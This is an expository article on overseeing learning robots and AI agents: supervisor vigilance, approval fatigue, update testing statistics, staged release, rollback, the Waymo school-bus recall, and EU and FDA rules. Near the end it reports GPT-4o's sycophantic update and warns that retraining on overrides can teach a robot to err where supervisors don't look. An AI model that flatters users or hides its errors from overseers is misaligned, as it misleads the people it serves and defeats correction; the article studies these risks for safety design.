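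An agent that learned from refusals would therefore appear more than three times safer late in the session, even if it proposed dangerous commands at the same rate throughout, which closely matches the campus calculation. It would also learn very little from approvals when vigilance is low. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous and people approve every safe one. An approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.1% if the person's vigilance is 0.9, but only to 0.95% if it is 0.05.

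The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so real users may do better. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to find fault with manual approval, since it used the study to support an automated check that lets its agent work longer. Still, 13.6% is so low that these problems are unlikely to fully explain it.

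People approve 97% of the agent's permission requests in ordinary use. That figure alone doesn't prove overtrust, because most requests are probably safe, but it fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Together, the two studies suggest that experienced users give up little protection when they stop approving each action. But neither study planted errors for users who had switched to monitoring, so they don't show that monitoring catches dangerous actions.

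### Which remedies work?

A robot could show how confident it is, so that the supervisor knows when to look up. Suppose it flags the 20% of crossings that contain 80% of its bad actions, and the supervisor's vigilance is 0.9 at those crossings and 0.15 at the rest. Average vigilance is still 0.3, but the supervisor now catches 75% of bad actions instead of 30%. If 10% of actions are bad, uncaught errors fall from 7% to 2.5% of all actions.

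This works only if the confidence comes from somewhere other than overrides. If it comes from overrides, the supervisor's inattention lowers the override rate, the robot displays more confidence, and the supervisor relaxes further. Even with good flags, 2.5% of actions at the unflagged crossings in this example are bad but the override rate is only about 0.4%, so the robot will keep rating those crossings as safe.

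AMRL proposes that a robot asking for help should also offer evidence for its level of confidence. An explanation such as "the sun is in my camera" gives the supervisor something to check. But information about failures doesn't always change people's behaviour. Some volunteers in the evacuation study had heard that the robot was broken and followed it anyway. Uber's operators learned about their system's limitations in training, and they routinely met people crossing the road outside crosswalks.

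Planted errors are the best way to measure vigilance, though Anthropic's study didn't test whether they also improve it. Its planted commands were harmless because only the text on the screen changed. A campus robot can't endanger people to test its supervisor, but it could ask for approval of a route through a closed gate, or show a remote operator a simulated hazard while standing still. The developer must keep these tests out of the competence record, or the robot will learn from planted errors as if they were its own mistakes. If tests greatly outnumber real hazards, supervisors may start to treat every hazard as a test.

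After the crash, Uber installed cameras that monitor the operator in the driver's seat. If the operator looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a manager. Uber also brought back the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the failures in oversight, but it didn't measure how much they improved vigilance.

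Attention monitoring could also correct the robot's record. Suppose a supervisor watches 33 of 100 crossings, catches three bad actions, and looks at a phone during the rest. The override rate is 3% across all crossings but 9% across the watched ones, which is close to the true bad-action rate of 10%. Basich and colleagues cite earlier work that used live video to estimate whether an operator was mentally available, though its purpose was to decide who should be in control. Video can show where someone is looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. The watched crossings may also be unusually risky if people look up only when something seems wrong.

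The safest designs don't rely only on people staying alert. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two could interfere. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo, the car's manufacturer, found that this braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later found a way to keep the braking on. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed.

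### When people trust the robot too little

A supervisor can also override a robot that is doing well, and then the robot learns too little autonomy. The two robots in this table have almost the same override rate.

| | Good robot, nervous supervisor | Poor robot, calmer supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 1% | 10% |
| Bad actions overridden | 100% | 90% |
| Good actions overridden | 10% | 2% |
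| Total override rate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Share of overrides that were needed | 9% | 83% |

A competence model that counts overrides would treat the robots as equally competent. Even if the good robot never made another mistake, its override rate would still be 10%, so with a 5% limit it would stay under supervision forever.

As the last row of the table suggests, a reviewer can replay a sample of overrides in simulation and judge whether the robot's planned action would have been safe. If most of the overrides were unnecessary, the designer can retrain the supervisor or give those overrides less weight. An inaccurate simulation can make the reviewer's judgement wrong.

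Anthropic argues that people give its agents less autonomy than the agents could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In practice, only about 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how long a person would need and the other how long the agent ran. A 50% success rate is also too low to justify leaving an agent unsupervised on important tasks.

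Undertrust is usually less dangerous than overtrust, so it makes sense to start a robot below its apparent competence. But too much caution can also lead to overtrust. If a robot asks permission for fifty easy doors, its supervisor learns to press "approve" without looking, and the next request may be for a busy crossing. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of plans. Many of those rejections may reflect preferences rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when a question is worth answering. A delivery robot might therefore do better to ask once about its whole route than to ask at every door.

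## How can an update be tested, limited and reversed?

Suppose engineers have retrained the campus robot on a month of overrides because it kept misjudging traffic at the library gate. The new version may now judge that traffic correctly, but it may also have learned from a careless override, lost the ability to open a door, or started making mistakes where supervisors no longer look. The developer can deal with these problems in seven steps.

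| Step | What it can catch or undo | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the feedback | Wrong, repeated or forged records | Mistakes that most supervisors share |
| Replay on stored cases | Lost skill in known situations | What would happen after the robot acts differently |
| Simulation | Bad consequences of new behaviour | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Running silently beside the old version | Strange choices in today's conditions | Mistakes both versions make, and people's reactions |
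| Limited release | Fairly common failures | Rare failures, and places outside the release |
| Monitoring | Failures that leave a record | Failures nobody notices |
| Rollback | Faults the old version didn't have | Harm already done |

An update can change the policy, the failure predictor or the autonomy profile. A new policy's effects appear only when the robot acts on it. A new failure predictor can run on a working robot without affecting its behavior, so most of its testing can be done this way, as long as the policy stays the same. A new permission in the autonomy profile doesn't change how the robot drives, but it can let the robot drive without the person who would have caught its mistakes.

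If the policy, the predictor's threshold and the robot's permissions all change at the same time, it is hard to tell which change caused a later near miss. It is safer to release the new policy at a lower level of autonomy, reset the predictor's threshold using the new policy's runs, and only then consider restoring the robot's earlier permissions.

### Screening the feedback

At the crossing in the earlier example, the robot had 2 overrides in 10 attempts, which gave an estimated override rate of 25%. If a student gets hold of a supervisor's tablet and logs 20 crossings without an override, the record becomes 2 overrides in 30 attempts and the estimate drops to 9%. That is below the navigation simulation's 15% limit for unsupervised driving. If the developer limits each person to five recorded attempts, the estimate drops only to 18%, and the robot stays supervised.

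The developer can also make supervisors log in, reject duplicate records, and question approvals that arrive faster than anyone could look at the picture. Forged approvals are more dangerous than forged overrides, which mostly waste people's time. So the robot can act on an override immediately, but count an approval towards more autonomy only after it has been checked. Somebody could still take the robot out of service by overriding it constantly, so the developer should eventually review overrides too.

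Some bad corrections look normal until a policy has learned from them. Agia's method traces a policy's failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them. It uses influence functions to estimate how the result would change if one demonstration were missing, without retraining the policy each time. The developer can then remove the harmful demonstrations, but only after the policy has failed, preferably in a test.

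### Testing before the new version takes control

Replaying old sensor recordings to the new policy helps engineers decide how much of the override record still applies to it, and is also a good way to find skills the policy has lost. They should keep these recordings out of the training data, or the policy may pass by memorizing them. But a recording can't show how a driver would have reacted if the robot had pulled out earlier.

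Developers can test an update in a simulator. When the F4R system of Yu and colleagues rebuilds a failure in simulation for training, it varies only what seems relevant to that failure, such as an object's position, and keeps everything else fixed. A developer could build separate scenes in the same way to test whether the robot has learned to handle a whole family of similar situations. These tests would be less useful for finding new kinds of failure, because every scene is based on a failure that has already happened.

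F4R needs a person only to scan the workspace at the start, and it redeploys the retrained policy automatically. Automatic redeployment may be acceptable for an arm putting cups on coasters, but on a campus it would mean that nobody could refuse a bad update before it took effect.

The new version can next run on a working robot while the old version drives. It receives live sensor data and records what it would do. If the two versions agree on 970 of 1,000 crossings, engineers can concentrate on the other 30. They should also review a sample of the 970, since both versions may be making the same mistake.

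Silent running is a better test for a new failure predictor, because engineers can compare its alarms with the old policy's real successes and failures. They can also log which levels of autonomy a new competence model would have chosen, but the log can't show whether supervisors would have grown careless after granting them.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Eventually the new policy has to be tested by letting it drive the robot. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. After 30 trials without a failure, the bound is about 9.5%. A robot that fails on one trial in eleven would still pass such a test about 6% of the time.

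| Failures seen | Trials for a bound of 10% | Trials for a bound of 1% | Trials for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | About 6,290 |

These numbers assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the robot makes ten crossings a day for 30 days, and the weather determines whether each day's ten all go well or all go badly. The 300 crossings then provide only as much evidence as 30, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), assessors can't be completely certain that trials are independent, so they should include their doubt in the calculation. A simple precaution is to spread the trials over many days, places and supervisors.

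A "clean" trial must also be one in which someone would have noticed a failure. If the supervisor catches only 30% of bad crossings, 299 crossings without an override show that the override rate is probably below 1%, but the robot's failure rate could still be as high as 3.3%. With that supervisor, it would take about 1,000 crossings without an override to show that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

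The old version's record can't make up for missing evidence about the new one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes research on what an assessor can claim when a new system replaces an old one and the evidence suggests that it is no worse. The research uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor chooses, from all the starting beliefs that fit their evidence, the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion.

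A simplified example shows why the old version's record isn't enough. Suppose the old version had 299 clean trials, and engineers are 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Their 10% doubt about the update exceeds the 5% that a 95% claim allows, however good the old record was. Thirty clean trials of the new version would reduce that doubt, but how much depends on how often a worse version would fail. Assuming a version that is no worse almost never fails, the doubt falls to about 0.5% if a worse one would fail 10% of the time, but only to about 6% if it would fail 2% of the time.

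A competence model that forgets old attempts has a similar problem. With a memory of about 100 attempts, it can hold no more evidence than 100 clean trials would provide, so its upper bound can't fall below about 3%. Even after 10,000 perfect crossings, it can't support a 1% claim. A memory of 300 attempts could, but it would be slower to detect a decline. If the override rate jumped from 5% to 40%, the estimate would take about 100 attempts to pass 15%, compared with 34 for the shorter memory. The robot could keep both memories, using the short one to decide when to give up autonomy and the long one to decide when to ask for more.

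### Looking at the results too often

Engineers usually look at the results while a test is still running. If the robot fails on trial 12, they may be tempted to adjust something minor and restart the count until they get 30 clean trials in a row. If the adjustments do nothing and the robot's true failure rate stays at 10%, it has only a 4% chance of passing a single test of 30 trials. But if the engineers keep going for up to 300 trials, the robot has about a 75% chance of completing 30 clean trials in a row at some point.

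A sequential test lets engineers check the results early because the checks are planned in advance. For example, engineers who want a 1% bound on the failure rate could plan to accept the robot after 368 trials with no failures, or after 555 trials with at most one. A robot that fails 1% of the time has at most a 2.5% chance of passing each check, so its total chance of being accepted is at most 5%. Because of the second check, even a robot with no failures needs 368 trials, 69 more than the usual 299.

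*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential method for comparing two robot policies. The evaluator first chooses the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better. After each trial of both policies, the evaluator uses the number of successes so far to decide whether the new policy is better, the old one is better, or testing should continue. STEP divides the permitted risk among the possible stopping points, so checking after every trial doesn't increase the total risk. If the evidence is still weak after the last planned trial, the test ends without a decision.

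In tests, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods, and it saved the most on close comparisons. In one comparison across several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated runs. This matters because robotics researchers often have time for only 10 to 60 trials per setting. STEP assumes that all trials come independently from the same mix of conditions. It also compares only overall success rates, so a new policy could win the comparison even if it has started failing at one particular door.

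### Why the average can hide a worse robot

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much an average can leave out. They improved a robot arm's performance without changing its policy, by adding a monitor and a planner. The monitor uses camera images and the arm's position to estimate how close the policy is to completing its task. When progress seems to have stopped, the planner tests many short movements in a learned model of the scene, carries out the best one, and returns control to the policy.

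One simulation study ran ten tasks 300 times each, with and without the added interventions. Each pair of runs had the same starting position and random choices, so the two were identical until the monitor raised an alarm. Any difference in the result therefore came from the interventions.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Failures rescued | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 66.7% | 93.7% | 86 | 5 |
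| Put a bottle on the rack | 53.0% | 73.7% | 88 | 26 |
| Put a bottle on the cabinet | 80.3% | 79.3% | 9 | 12 |
| All ten tasks | 72.6% | 81.5% | 369 | 102 |

The overall gain of 8.9 percentage points is far too large to be chance. But the additions also caused 102 attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, or almost 5% of the policy's original successes. If a new failure does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a rescued attempt prevents, the new system is worse despite its higher success rate. That could easily be true of a delivery robot if a rescue gets it through a door on time and a new failure knocks somebody over.

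The decline on the cabinet task could be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 9 to 12 would occur about two-thirds of the time if rescues and breakages were equally likely. But Crosby and colleagues found a cause. The planner's model sometimes treated the thin bottle as grasped when it wasn't, and the arm tipped it over. Engineers should take such a cause seriously even when the counts alone are inconclusive.

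By my calculation from these figures, an unpaired test would need more than twice as many trials to measure the overall gain with the same precision. It would also give an engineer only two success rates, which don't show the number of breakages.

Trials can be paired exactly only in simulation. A real robot arm's success rate at opening a lunchbox rose from 40% in 120 trials to 60% in 50, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points.

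The monitor and planner also had different effects after the policy changed. Crosby and colleagues retrained the policy on its own successful runs, added the same monitor and planner, and tested the combination on four of the tasks. Average success rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. It rose from 81.0% to 95.3% for the middle drawer but fell from 75.3% to 66.0% for opening the top drawer and putting a bowl inside. On the second task, the monitor caught 88% of the new policy's failures, about the same as before, so the planner's corrections caused the drop. A failure predictor can therefore remain accurate after an update while the response to its alarms gets worse, so developers need to test the whole combination they intend to release.

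### Easy demotion, slow promotion

Restoring a robot's autonomy should take more evidence than removing it. A robot could lose permission to cross alone after two overrides in ten attempts, and regain it only after 299 clean supervised crossings and a person's approval. If its true override rate has risen to 40%, it has a 95% chance of losing permission within ten attempts. If the rate is still 1%, the chance is 0.4%. A developer who uses gated exploration would have to add the rule for removing permission.

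Once a robot crosses alone, the demotion rule also needs spot checks, accident reports and the robot's own failure alarms.

The time needed for promotion varies a lot from place to place. At a crossing the robot uses 20 times a day, 299 attempts take 15 days. At a door it uses three times a month, they would take more than eight years. Combining data from similar doors or several robots would shorten the wait, if they really are alike. Where a failure would only delay a parcel, a 10% bound on the failure rate may be enough, which requires 29 trials without a failure.

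For a dangerous crossing, the developer can compare the cost of supervision with the expected cost of crashes. Suppose supervision costs 1 per crossing, a crash costs 1,000, and a robot with a bad update crashes on 1% of its unsupervised crossings. The expected crash cost after a bad update is then 10 per unsupervised crossing. If a supervisor would prevent every crash, supervising all new versions is cheaper when more than one update in ten is that bad. If a crash costs 10,000, the threshold falls to one in a hundred.

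This result depends heavily on what share of crashes the supervisor would prevent. If it is only 30%, supervision is worth its cost only when more than one update in three is bad. A long trial with a bored supervisor can therefore cost a lot without protecting anyone. A shorter trial with several attentive supervisors, or one in which the robot crosses only when the road is empty, may be better.

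### Releasing to a few robots first

Releasing an update to only some robots matters mainly because people take time to react to failures. Suppose a university runs 100 robots that each make 20 crossings a day, and a new version fails on 1% of crossings. Engineers need a week to notice the problem, understand it and withdraw the update. In that week, there will be about 140 failures if every robot has the update, but only about seven if five robots do.

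Rare faults can go undetected in this step. Five robots would take 100 days on average to encounter a fault that occurs once in 10,000 crossings, while the full fleet would encounter it every five days. Somebody therefore has to keep monitoring after the full release and compare the two versions' failure rates at each place.

Waymo, which runs a fleet of driverless taxis, had such a fault in 2025. Its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The software then classed some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was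 out. The feature for giving way had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the fault came from its interaction with the new predictions.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in these cases and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles, starting on 5 November and finishing on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

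Ordinary driving tests could easily have missed the school-bus fault. In its October 2025 document opening an investigation, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, twelve citations in about seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles, although not every violation leads to a citation. Simulating many encounters with school buses would have been a better test than driving more miles, provided that the simulation included the conditions that led the software to classify the car as being in the way.

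A small real-world test may not be enough either. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour test with two Waymo cars and seven school buses from different manufacturers. The man who provided the buses said "another two or three violations" followed the test.

Waymo could also have limited the risk before anyone understood the fault. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked the company not to operate while the district's school buses were running. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cited the 19 incidents the district had documented and asked whether the company had stopped operating during those hours or would do so. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, a district spokesperson said Waymo had refused.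 In competence-aware terms, the district was asking for a temporary change to the autonomy profile. The change would have worked whatever the cause of the fault, though Waymo would have lost business for a few hours each school day.

### What happened after Waymo's fix

CBS News reported that Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January 2026, at least four of them since the November update. The company said its performance had improved materially and was better than human drivers' around school buses. It cited a school district figure of more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. That total doesn't show that Waymo performs better, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

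At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

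The car asked for help, as a competence-aware robot should, but the person's answer was wrong. Even perfect testing of the November fix would not have prevented this. A cautious design could require a second person to agree before a car passes something that might be a school bus, since a wrong answer could do much more harm than waiting. The developer should also keep such answers out of the training data until somebody has checked them against the video. Otherwise, the next version may learn to ignore flashing red lights on a bus.

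In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

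Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but that doesn't prove the fix failed. The period after the fix is much longer than the eight or nine weeks between the release and the fix, and people may report incidents more often once they know about the problem. To judge the fix, investigators would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each period, and would have to separate incidents with the original cause from those like the one in January.

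### Limits that don't depend on what the robot learned

Some protection should stay the same when the policy changes. One option is a simple, fixed safety controller that checks before each movement whether the robot could still reach a safe stop afterwards. If not, the controller overrides the learned policy and brakes. Engineers then have to verify the controller only once, instead of proving that every new policy is safe.

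Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s, takes half a second to respond, and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 1 m before it starts braking and another 2 m before it stops, so the controller must act at least 3 m before the kerb. On ice, if the robot can brake at only 0.25 m/s², the controller must act at least 9 m before the kerb. The controller works only if it doesn't overestimate how hard the robot can brake, its sensors detect the kerb, and stopping is safe, which it may not be in the middle of a road.

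A control barrier function is a more gradual limit. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, and restricts the robot's actions so that *h* can't fall too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

As *h* approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 m from a person standing still. With *d* as the distance in metres, h = d − 1. If the robot drives straight at the person at speed *v*, then *h* falls at a rate of *v*, and the condition becomes:

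v ≤ α(d − 1)

If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s from 5 m away, up to 1 m/s from 3 m away, and not at all from 1 m away. The learned policy can choose any speed within the limit. If it outputs a higher speed, the controller reduces that speed to the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the robot starts at a safe distance, measures the distance correctly and can change speed as fast as the formula requires. A heavy robot needs a more complicated formula that includes its braking. The controller also has to react quickly, because with α at 0.5, a robot that kept its speed unchanged for more than two seconds could use up the whole margin. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s from 3 m away, the formula requires the robot to back away at 0.5 m/s, which may be impossible if somebody is behind it.

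Both kinds of limit protect only against dangers the designer specified. Waymo reported in its filing that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people were still working fully when the cars passed the school buses. Those systems may well have reduced the risk of hitting a child, but they didn't make the cars obey the law. A separate rule against passing a bus with its stop arm extended would have helped, although the cars would still have needed to recognise the bus and its signals.

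Learned interventions don't provide the same guarantee. Crosby and colleagues also tested LatentSafe, a method that learns both what to avoid and how to respond, after adapting it from safety to task completion. When the task was to put a bottle on the rack, it turned 80 successes into failures and only seven failures into successes. This shows that adding a second learned controller can make a robot worse at its task, though it doesn't show how well LatentSafe would prevent accidents, which is what it was built for.

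Developers should record how often the fixed controller steps in. If that rate doubles after an update, the new policy may be relying on the controller, even if the robot has had no accidents.

### Going back to the old version

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

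The update did well on stored test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

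The problem arose partly because the user trial relied on the same kind of ratings as the training. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in both. Similarly, if engineers retrain a delivery robot to reduce overrides and then approve it because it gets fewer, they may have taught it to make its mistakes where supervisors don't notice. At least one release test should rely on a measure not used in training, such as the number of near misses an independent reviewer finds in recordings.

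OpenAI started the release on a Thursday and finished it on the Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when they rest only on testers' judgement and the measured results look good.

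A robot developer can follow the same order, first reducing the robots' autonomy, which takes effect quickly, and then restoring the old software. The robots should be parked during the switch, and engineers should practise the procedure before they need it. The old policy must be restored with its own failure predictor, alarm threshold and feedback record, or it will be judged on the withdrawn version's driving. The developer should check any corrections that people gave the withdrawn version before using them for training.

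Waymo dealt with the fault by releasing a new version instead of returning to the one from before August. This can be better when the faulty release also contains improvements that people need, but the new version must be tested separately.

Returning to an earlier version also carries risks. If the campus robot's old version last ran in September, its record is little help in predicting how it will drive on ice in January. After several weeks with a version that handled the library gate well, the supervisors may also have stopped watching the gate, where the old version will misjudge traffic again. The developer should tell them which problems are coming back and keep the robot under close supervision until they have adjusted.

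## What do safety rules require of machines that keep learning?

Safety approval usually applies to one version of a product, which the manufacturer or an independent assessor tests before copies are sold. A robot that revises its competence model whenever a supervisor steps in may differ from the tested version by the end of its first day. Regulators must therefore decide which changes a machine may make without a new approval, who must show that those changes are safe, and what the manufacturer must record.

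### Self-evolving machines in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. A delivery robot fits its definition of machinery, but the regulation doesn't cover ordinary cars, which have their own approval rules. A university that builds robots for its own use counts as their manufacturer.

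Manufacturers may check compliance themselves for most machines. They need an independent assessor, called a notified body, for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If a self-evolving pedestrian detector triggers the campus robot's emergency brake, the notified body has to assess that system but not the whole robot.

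The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the testing and certification company Intertek, argues that the term may cover a model with fixed parameters if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. On that reading, freezing the detector wouldn't avoid independent assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it may benefit from a broad definition. The European Commission is preparing an official guide, which won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, the official guide's editors hadn't fully approved their drafts on AI safety functions and were still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines.

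The Machinery Regulation limits what a machine may learn. Before sale, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine evolves in the intended way, and must set the limits of its safety functions. The design must prevent both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. A learning machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

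The regulation gives no figure for how unlikely a hazard must be before a change is acceptable. A retrained policy that passes 299 independent trials without a failure probably fails less than 1% of the time, but it could still pull out in front of a cyclist. A strict reading would forbid that update, while a looser one would allow any risk the manufacturer's assessment justified. The looser reading seems more likely, because the regulation elsewhere requires manufacturers to minimise the risks they can't eliminate.

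Manufacturers must also keep records:

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | At least 10 years after the machine goes on sale or into service |
| Later versions of safety software, and data on interventions | 5 years after the upload |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems in learning machines | 1 year after collection |

"Intervention" here probably means a change to the software, not a supervisor taking the controls, because the regulation uses the word that way in its rules against tampering. If so, it isn't clear that manufacturers have to keep records of the overrides a competence model learns from. One year is also a short time. If the robot uses a door three times a month, a year's records would cover 36 attempts. Even if none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 8%.

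### What may a remote supervisor do?

The regulation has extra rules for autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets somebody check on it remotely from time to time. If this function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. An "unsupervised" campus robot would therefore still need a working link to a supervisor, although nobody would have to watch it constantly.

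The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the robot or move it to a safe position. An operator who drives the robot across a road would probably come under the rules for remote control instead. The function must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, including impending ones. This comes close to requiring a failure predictor, which might itself need independent assessment if it is learned.

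The robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders, so a manufacturer can't rely solely on a human taking over to prevent accidents. The regulation also directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is hard to reconcile with having someone watch hundreds of crossings while the robot qualifies for more autonomy.

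### The AI Act and the 2026 omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with learning in use. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, known in the Act as feedback loops. The overtrust loop seems to fit this description, but there the robot's outputs affect later inputs through a person's attention, and the Act leaves unclear whether that counts. The Act's separate rules on human oversight cover people's tendency to rely too much on a system.

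Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if it wasn't foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A developer could therefore define a range of permitted learning before release.

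The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on feedback loops, human oversight, logs and incident reporting. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Unless the Commission acts sooner, the Machinery Regulation will apply without them for about a year and a half.

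The omnibus lists the rules that the Commission must carry over, but the article that exempts predetermined changes isn't among them. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification, which also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. But it doesn't specify what counts as a plan or how detailed one has to be.

The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act to systems whose providers intend them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for automation or service efficiency don't qualify. A developer might therefore present a competence model as a way to save staff time, even though it decides which crossings need a supervisor. It would make more sense to classify the model by what happens when it is wrong.

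Products that remain directly under the AI Act have a grace period. If a developer lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives developers a reason to keep an old design even when an update would make it safer. The omnibus doesn't specify when a system's own learning counts as a change to its design.

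### Approving changes before they happen

Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application if it follows the plan. In its 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

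In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated an earlier version of the idea with software that raises alarms in intensive care. If the plan covered retraining to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies, the manufacturer could make that change without further review. But it would need a new review to claim that the software could predict emergencies if the plan didn't cover that claim.

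The FDA doesn't regulate delivery robots, but a similar plan could work for retraining the campus robot at the library gate:

| Part of the plan | Campus robot |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain how the robot judges traffic at the gate, without changing its speed limits or permitted levels of autonomy |
| Protocol | Use only checked corrections, test old skills on stored cases, require 299 clean supervised crossings, and release to five robots first |
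| Impact assessment | Identify what could get worse at other crossings, who could get hurt, and how the fixed safety controller and rollback would limit the harm |

Such a plan is harder to write for a robot that learns continuously, because the developer can specify how the robot will learn and which limits it must respect, but not what it will have learned by a given date.

### Vehicles, aircraft and industrial robots

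US carmakers certify their own vehicles and generally don't need the government's approval before releasing new software. But if they discover a safety defect, they must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix it for free. The fix counts as a recall even if the car downloads it, as with Waymo's school-bus update. Manufacturers can therefore repair faults quickly, but the recall process begins only after somebody has found one. The law covers vehicles built mainly for public roads, so it may not apply to a robot built for pavements and campus paths.

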